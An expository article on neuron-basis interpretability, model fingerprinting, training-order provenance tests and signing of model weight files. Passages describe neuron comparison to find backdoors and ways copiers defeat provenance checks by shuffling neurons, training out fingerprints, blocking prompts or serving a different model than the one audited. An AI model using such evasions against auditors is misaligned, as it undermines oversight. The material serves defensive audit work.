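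Several groups have since returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

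Cammarata attributes most of the apparent muddle to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, an output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

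*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the expert neurons' activations and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

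The known symmetries affect these claims differently.

| Claim | Shuffled neurons | Rescaled neurons | Rotated stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% of neuron poles have one main job | Survives | Survives if each neuron has its own threshold | Survives |
| A neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A neuron's output keeps its meaning across most layers | Survives | Survives | Survives |
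| The strongest 7.8% of activations nearly suffice | Survives | Can fail | Survives |

All four claims still hold after a rotation of the stream because a neuron's input weights rotate with it, so every activation stays the same. The claim about layers holds because the same rotation applies to the whole model. If each layer could have its own rotation, an output moved to another layer would lose its meaning, but a standard transformer has nowhere to store the extra matrices this would require.

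Reversing a neuron's sign swaps its two poles, so a count that includes both stays the same. What the neuron adds to the residual stream also stays the same, because it is the activation times the neuron's output weights, and both change sign. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" in two unrelated settings, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. Its activations are negative in both settings, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. In an equivalent weight file, the same neuron could add "John" with positive activations.

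The sparsity result is more sensitive to rescaling because it ranks different neurons by the strength of their activations. Suppose two neurons have activations of 4 and 1, and output weights of length 1 and 3. They add vectors of length 4 and 3 to the stream, and a rule that keeps the stronger activation keeps the first neuron. Multiplying the second neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 doesn't change the function, but the rule now keeps the second neuron. Rescaling a whole model this way could make it look much less sparse. The same small set of neurons would still suffice, and ranking neurons by activation times the length of the output weights would give the same order before and after rescaling.

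Sparsity also looks less impressive when measured by the number of neurons needed than by their share. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had left out a shared expert that processes every token, and with it included, their model needs 12% of its active neurons.

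An earlier paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, reports that principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, explain the image classifier AlexNet better than its neurons do. Principal components also depend on the choice of coordinates, since doubling one neuron's activation quadruples its variance and can turn the components towards that neuron. The best choice of coordinates may also differ between parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects heavy compression in the residual stream, where many layers share a few thousand dimensions, but not among the neurons of feed-forward layers.

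An auditor who uses neurons does not need a stored dictionary of directions, because the neurons are part of the model file. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours such as backdoors. That comparison works only if each index refers to the same neuron in both files. A provider that ran the fine-tuning can rely on this. An auditor who receives the file from an unknown source has to match the neurons first and correct their scales and signs, and any mismatched neuron will look as if fine-tuning had changed it completely.

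## Behavioural tests and file signatures

An auditor who tests only a model's outputs doesn't need to match neurons, and the result stays the same under every function-preserving transformation, including any that nobody has discovered yet. A cryptographic signature, by contrast, covers every bit of the weight file, so even a harmless reordering of the neurons invalidates it.

### Secret prompts with expected answers

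An owner can train a model to give particular answers to secret prompts, then try those prompts on a suspected copy. Researchers usually call these pairs of prompts and answers fingerprints, although the owner plants them. The check works through an API, so the owner doesn't need the suspected copy's weights.

A host can easily spot and block prompts made of random tokens. Ordinary English prompts are harder to spot, but training a model to give random answers to them damages it after a few hundred prompt-answer pairs. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses answers that are sensible but uncommon, such as "Deutsch" as the official language of Germany. The method skips the most likely next tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. During training, it also keeps pulling the weights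 back towards the original model and mixes in ordinary text.

They planted 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B this way without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. In a model with 8,192 pairs, more than 60% survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common set of instructions and answers. With 1,024 pairs, 77% survived, compared with 8.9% for English prompts with random answers. (Rescaling the weights before fine-tuning might change how fast the model forgets the answers.)

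Having many pairs makes false alarms very unlikely. If the owner picks each answer at random from k candidates and keeps the choice secret, an unrelated model gives the expected answer with a probability of at most 1/k. For M pairs and a threshold of m matches, the probability of a false alarm is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

With k = 3 and a threshold of 60%, this is 24% for 10 pairs but less than one in a million for 100.

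An owner can also give each customer's copy a different set of pairs. A shuffle can't erase these, though it can erase the permutation marks of Fernandez and colleagues. But customers who compare their copies could refuse to answer any prompt on which the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore give each pair to a random selection of customers, so that colluders share some pairs. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluders, the owner almost always caught one of them when there were more than 2,048 pairs in total, or about 500 per copy.

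Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) got much worse results with the same method in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*. They planted up to 1,024 pairs in three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the owner's test failed every time after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and also when the host added a short instruction to acknowledge the user's question. Gloaguen's team used the instruction-tuned version of the model, while Nasery's team used the base version, which may explain part of the difference. Survival rates evidently depend a good deal on the set-up.

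Xiong, Wu and colleagues point out in *iSeal* that an owner who goes to court may have to reveal at least one prompt and its expected answer, which the thief can then train out of the model or share with others. The thief also controls the API and can alter its answers. In iSeal, a secret encoder outside the model generates the prompts, and the judge accepts answers that are close enough to the expected ones. The method identified all 12 language models tested, under more than ten attacks.

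Gloaguen and colleagues instead plant a faint statistical pattern in all the model's answers on one subject or in one language, such as French. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine which tokens in the vocabulary are "green" and which are "red", and the model learns to favour green ones when the prompt is in French. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token reply that is 52% green is only 0.6 standard deviations above chance, which is unremarkable. The same share across 1,000 such replies is about 18 standard deviations above chance. The owner detected the pattern in every test, including after half the weights had been pruned and after fine-tuning on French conversations. A host who knew that French answers carried the pattern could block all French prompts, but would lose its French-speaking users.

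### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, developed a test that works without planting anything in the model. Language models keep traces of everything they train on, but later texts partly overwrite earlier ones, as on a palimpsest, a parchment that has been erased and reused. A model's descendants should therefore assign slightly higher probability to texts from late in its training than to those from early on.

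The owner takes a sample of n training texts and measures how likely the suspect model finds each one. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the owner divides by the likelihood under an unrelated reference model. The test statistic ρ is the rank correlation between

log[p_suspect(xᵢ) / p_reference(xᵢ)] and tᵢ,

where tᵢ is the point in training at which the owner's model saw text xᵢ. If the owner shuffled the data before training, as developers usually do, an unrelated model can favour the later texts only by chance. The p-value is then exact, whatever the data contains. This is the same reasoning as in the neuron-order test of Zhu and colleagues, but a copier who can reorder neurons can't reorder a training run that has already happened.

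The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. The p-value comes from

t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)).

A correlation of 0.01 gives t ≈ 1 with 10,000 texts, which is no evidence of a relation. With a million texts, it gives t ≈ 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with public training data. For 25 of the 29 Pythia descendants, the p-value was at most 10⁻⁸. The four exceptions were all small models, and three had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. All 12 OLMo descendants had p-values below 10⁻⁴. The test also revealed that a widely used Pythia model, supposedly trained on data without duplicates, was mislabelled, because it matched the order of the data with duplicates with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

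The p-value depends heavily on the reference model. In one test of a Pythia model on 20 million tokens, it was 8 × 10⁻²⁰ when the reference was a Pythia model of the same size trained on nearly the same data in a different order. It was 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference and 0.21 without a reference. Most developers don't have a reference model this similar to their own.

The test works best when the suspect's API reveals token probabilities, but the owner can also estimate them from generated text. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that this costs about $179 for 8 million short texts, at May 2025 prices for a small OpenAI model. Working only from text that someone has published is harder. A version that looks for phrases from the training data needed more than a million tokens to get a median p-value below 0.05. Another version needs only a few hundred tokens, but the owner must retrain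 several copies of the model on reshuffled data from the last part of training.

An outsider also has to trust the owner's record of the training order. A dishonest owner could measure the suspect model's likelihoods first and then invent an order that matches them. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who want to keep their data private could disclose the order of only one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. That would let outsiders run the test, but it wouldn't show that the order is genuine.

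### Similar outputs without common origin

Simply comparing two models' outputs is much less reliable. Zhu and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 and eight other models of the same architecture. The divergence is zero for identical predictions, so a lower logarithm of the divergence means more similar outputs.

| Model | Relation to Llama 2 | Log of divergence from Llama 2 |
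|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (first version) | Independent | −11.10 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Descendant | −10.87 |
| Amber | Independent | −10.69 |
| CodeLlama | Descendant | −10.62 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | Independent | −10.40 |
| Orca 2 | Descendant | −10.34 |
| Llemma | Descendant | −10.24 |
| OpenLLaMA | Independent | −8.38 |

The first version of LLaMA, an independent model, was closer to Llama 2 than any of Llama 2's descendants were. Amber, also independent, was closer than the descendant CodeLlama, so no threshold separates independent models from descendants. Fine-tuning makes a model's outputs less like its parent's, while training on similar data makes the outputs of unrelated models more alike.

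Kuditipudi and colleagues found the same problem with a published test that counts matching tokens in two models' outputs. Two Pythia models trained separately on similar data had a similarity of 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and its fine-tuned descendant. Models from other developers scored between 0.49 and 0.65, so the test would have classified the two separately trained models as related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵.

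Secret answers and the order of training data are better evidence because they depend on the owner's random choices, which another developer using the same data and recipe would match only by chance. Even these tests can't distinguish a copy from an independent model with exactly the same outputs.

### Hashing and signing a model

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. To sign a file, its publisher combines the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file hasn't changed.

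Large models consist of many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing them together. The publisher lists the hash of every file, including the weights, settings and tokenizer, and signs the list. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. Publishers can sign with their own keys or with Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an online identity. Sigstore also records the signatures in a log (*Sentry*, 2025).

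Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models, though its *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. The OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* reported in July 2026 that the model-sharing site Kaggle was adding signatures at upload. Programs such as PyTorch might later check signatures automatically when loading a model, but did not yet do so.

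A valid signature shows that a file is the one the signer released. It doesn't show that the model is safe, since a publisher can sign a model that contains a backdoor. It also doesn't show that the signer trained the model, since anyone can sign a copy of someone else's.

### Failed and missing signatures

A failed signature check shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change was harmless. Swapping the neurons of the two-neuron network turns its weights from (2, −1, 3, 4) into (−1, 2, 4, 3), which changes the hash but not the function. Changing the original network's last weight from 4 to 7 also changes the hash, but it alters the function too. A user who runs NeuPerm on downloaded models therefore has to check the signature before shuffling the neurons.

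A missing signature is not evidence about descent either. Someone who copies the weights can delete the signature, which is a separate file, or sign the copy with a new key.

Legitimate changes to a model file routinely break its signature. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that people who run models on their own computers mostly use quantised files, usually made by someone other than the developer. That person can sign the new file, but the signature doesn't prove that the file came from the developer's weights. To prove this, someone else has to repeat the quantisation and get exactly the same bits. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such files, and none recorded enough information to do so.

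The missing information can be small. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the files in four repositories that disclosed more than most. The published details weren't enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. When they supplied two missing details (a compiler setting for rounding and the exact recipe for each matrix), seven of eight files matched bit for bit on standard PC processors.

A developer who shuffles a model for a good reason could use the same approach and publish the permutation. Anyone could then apply it to the signed original and check that the result has the same hash as the shuffled model. Rotations and most rescalings are harder to reproduce exactly because rounding can differ between machines, and accepting small differences would weaken the check. Liu and Tsai found that a statistical test could distinguish rounding differences from tampering when there was enough tampering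 and it was spread evenly over the file, but the test missed a targeted change to the embeddings.

### Signing at calibration

A signature lets an auditor detect any change to the weights between calibration and reading. Auditors sign the weight file when they fit a probe, record a fingerprint or label neurons, and check the signature before each later use of the result. If the signature is valid, every neuron still has the same position, scale and sign, and the residual stream has the same basis.

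After a quarter turn of the stream, the chemistry probe (1, 0) detects French instead of chemistry. The rotated file has a different hash, so the auditor knows not to use the old probe on it. The auditor can then ask for the signed file, or match the two files and recalibrate the probe.

Shuffling a model's neurons before calibration doesn't affect a probe, because the auditor fits the probe to whatever coordinates the file has. But an ancestry test that relies on neuron order needs a signature made at the end of training by someone with no reason to disguise the model, because a copier can shuffle the neurons and then sign the result. OpenSSF's method computes the hash during training or immediately after, which is early enough if the trainer is honest.

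Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new model needs its own signature, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes. A provider that does the fine-tuning itself can sign both versions and state that the new one came from the original. OpenSSF plans for version 2 of its format to put such statements in the same file as the signature.

A dated signature can also protect people from false accusations. Before anyone else releases a related model, an owner could publish a signed hash of the weights and the training order, which would reveal neither. The owner could not later reorder the neurons to fit a suspect model, or invent a training order that fits its likelihoods, because the hash would no longer match.

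File signatures don't help prevent harmful fine-tuning, since people who train their own copies have no reason to check them. They also don't show what a remote provider is running. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that signing model files doesn't cover the outputs. A provider could show an auditor the signed file and answer customers' questions with another model.
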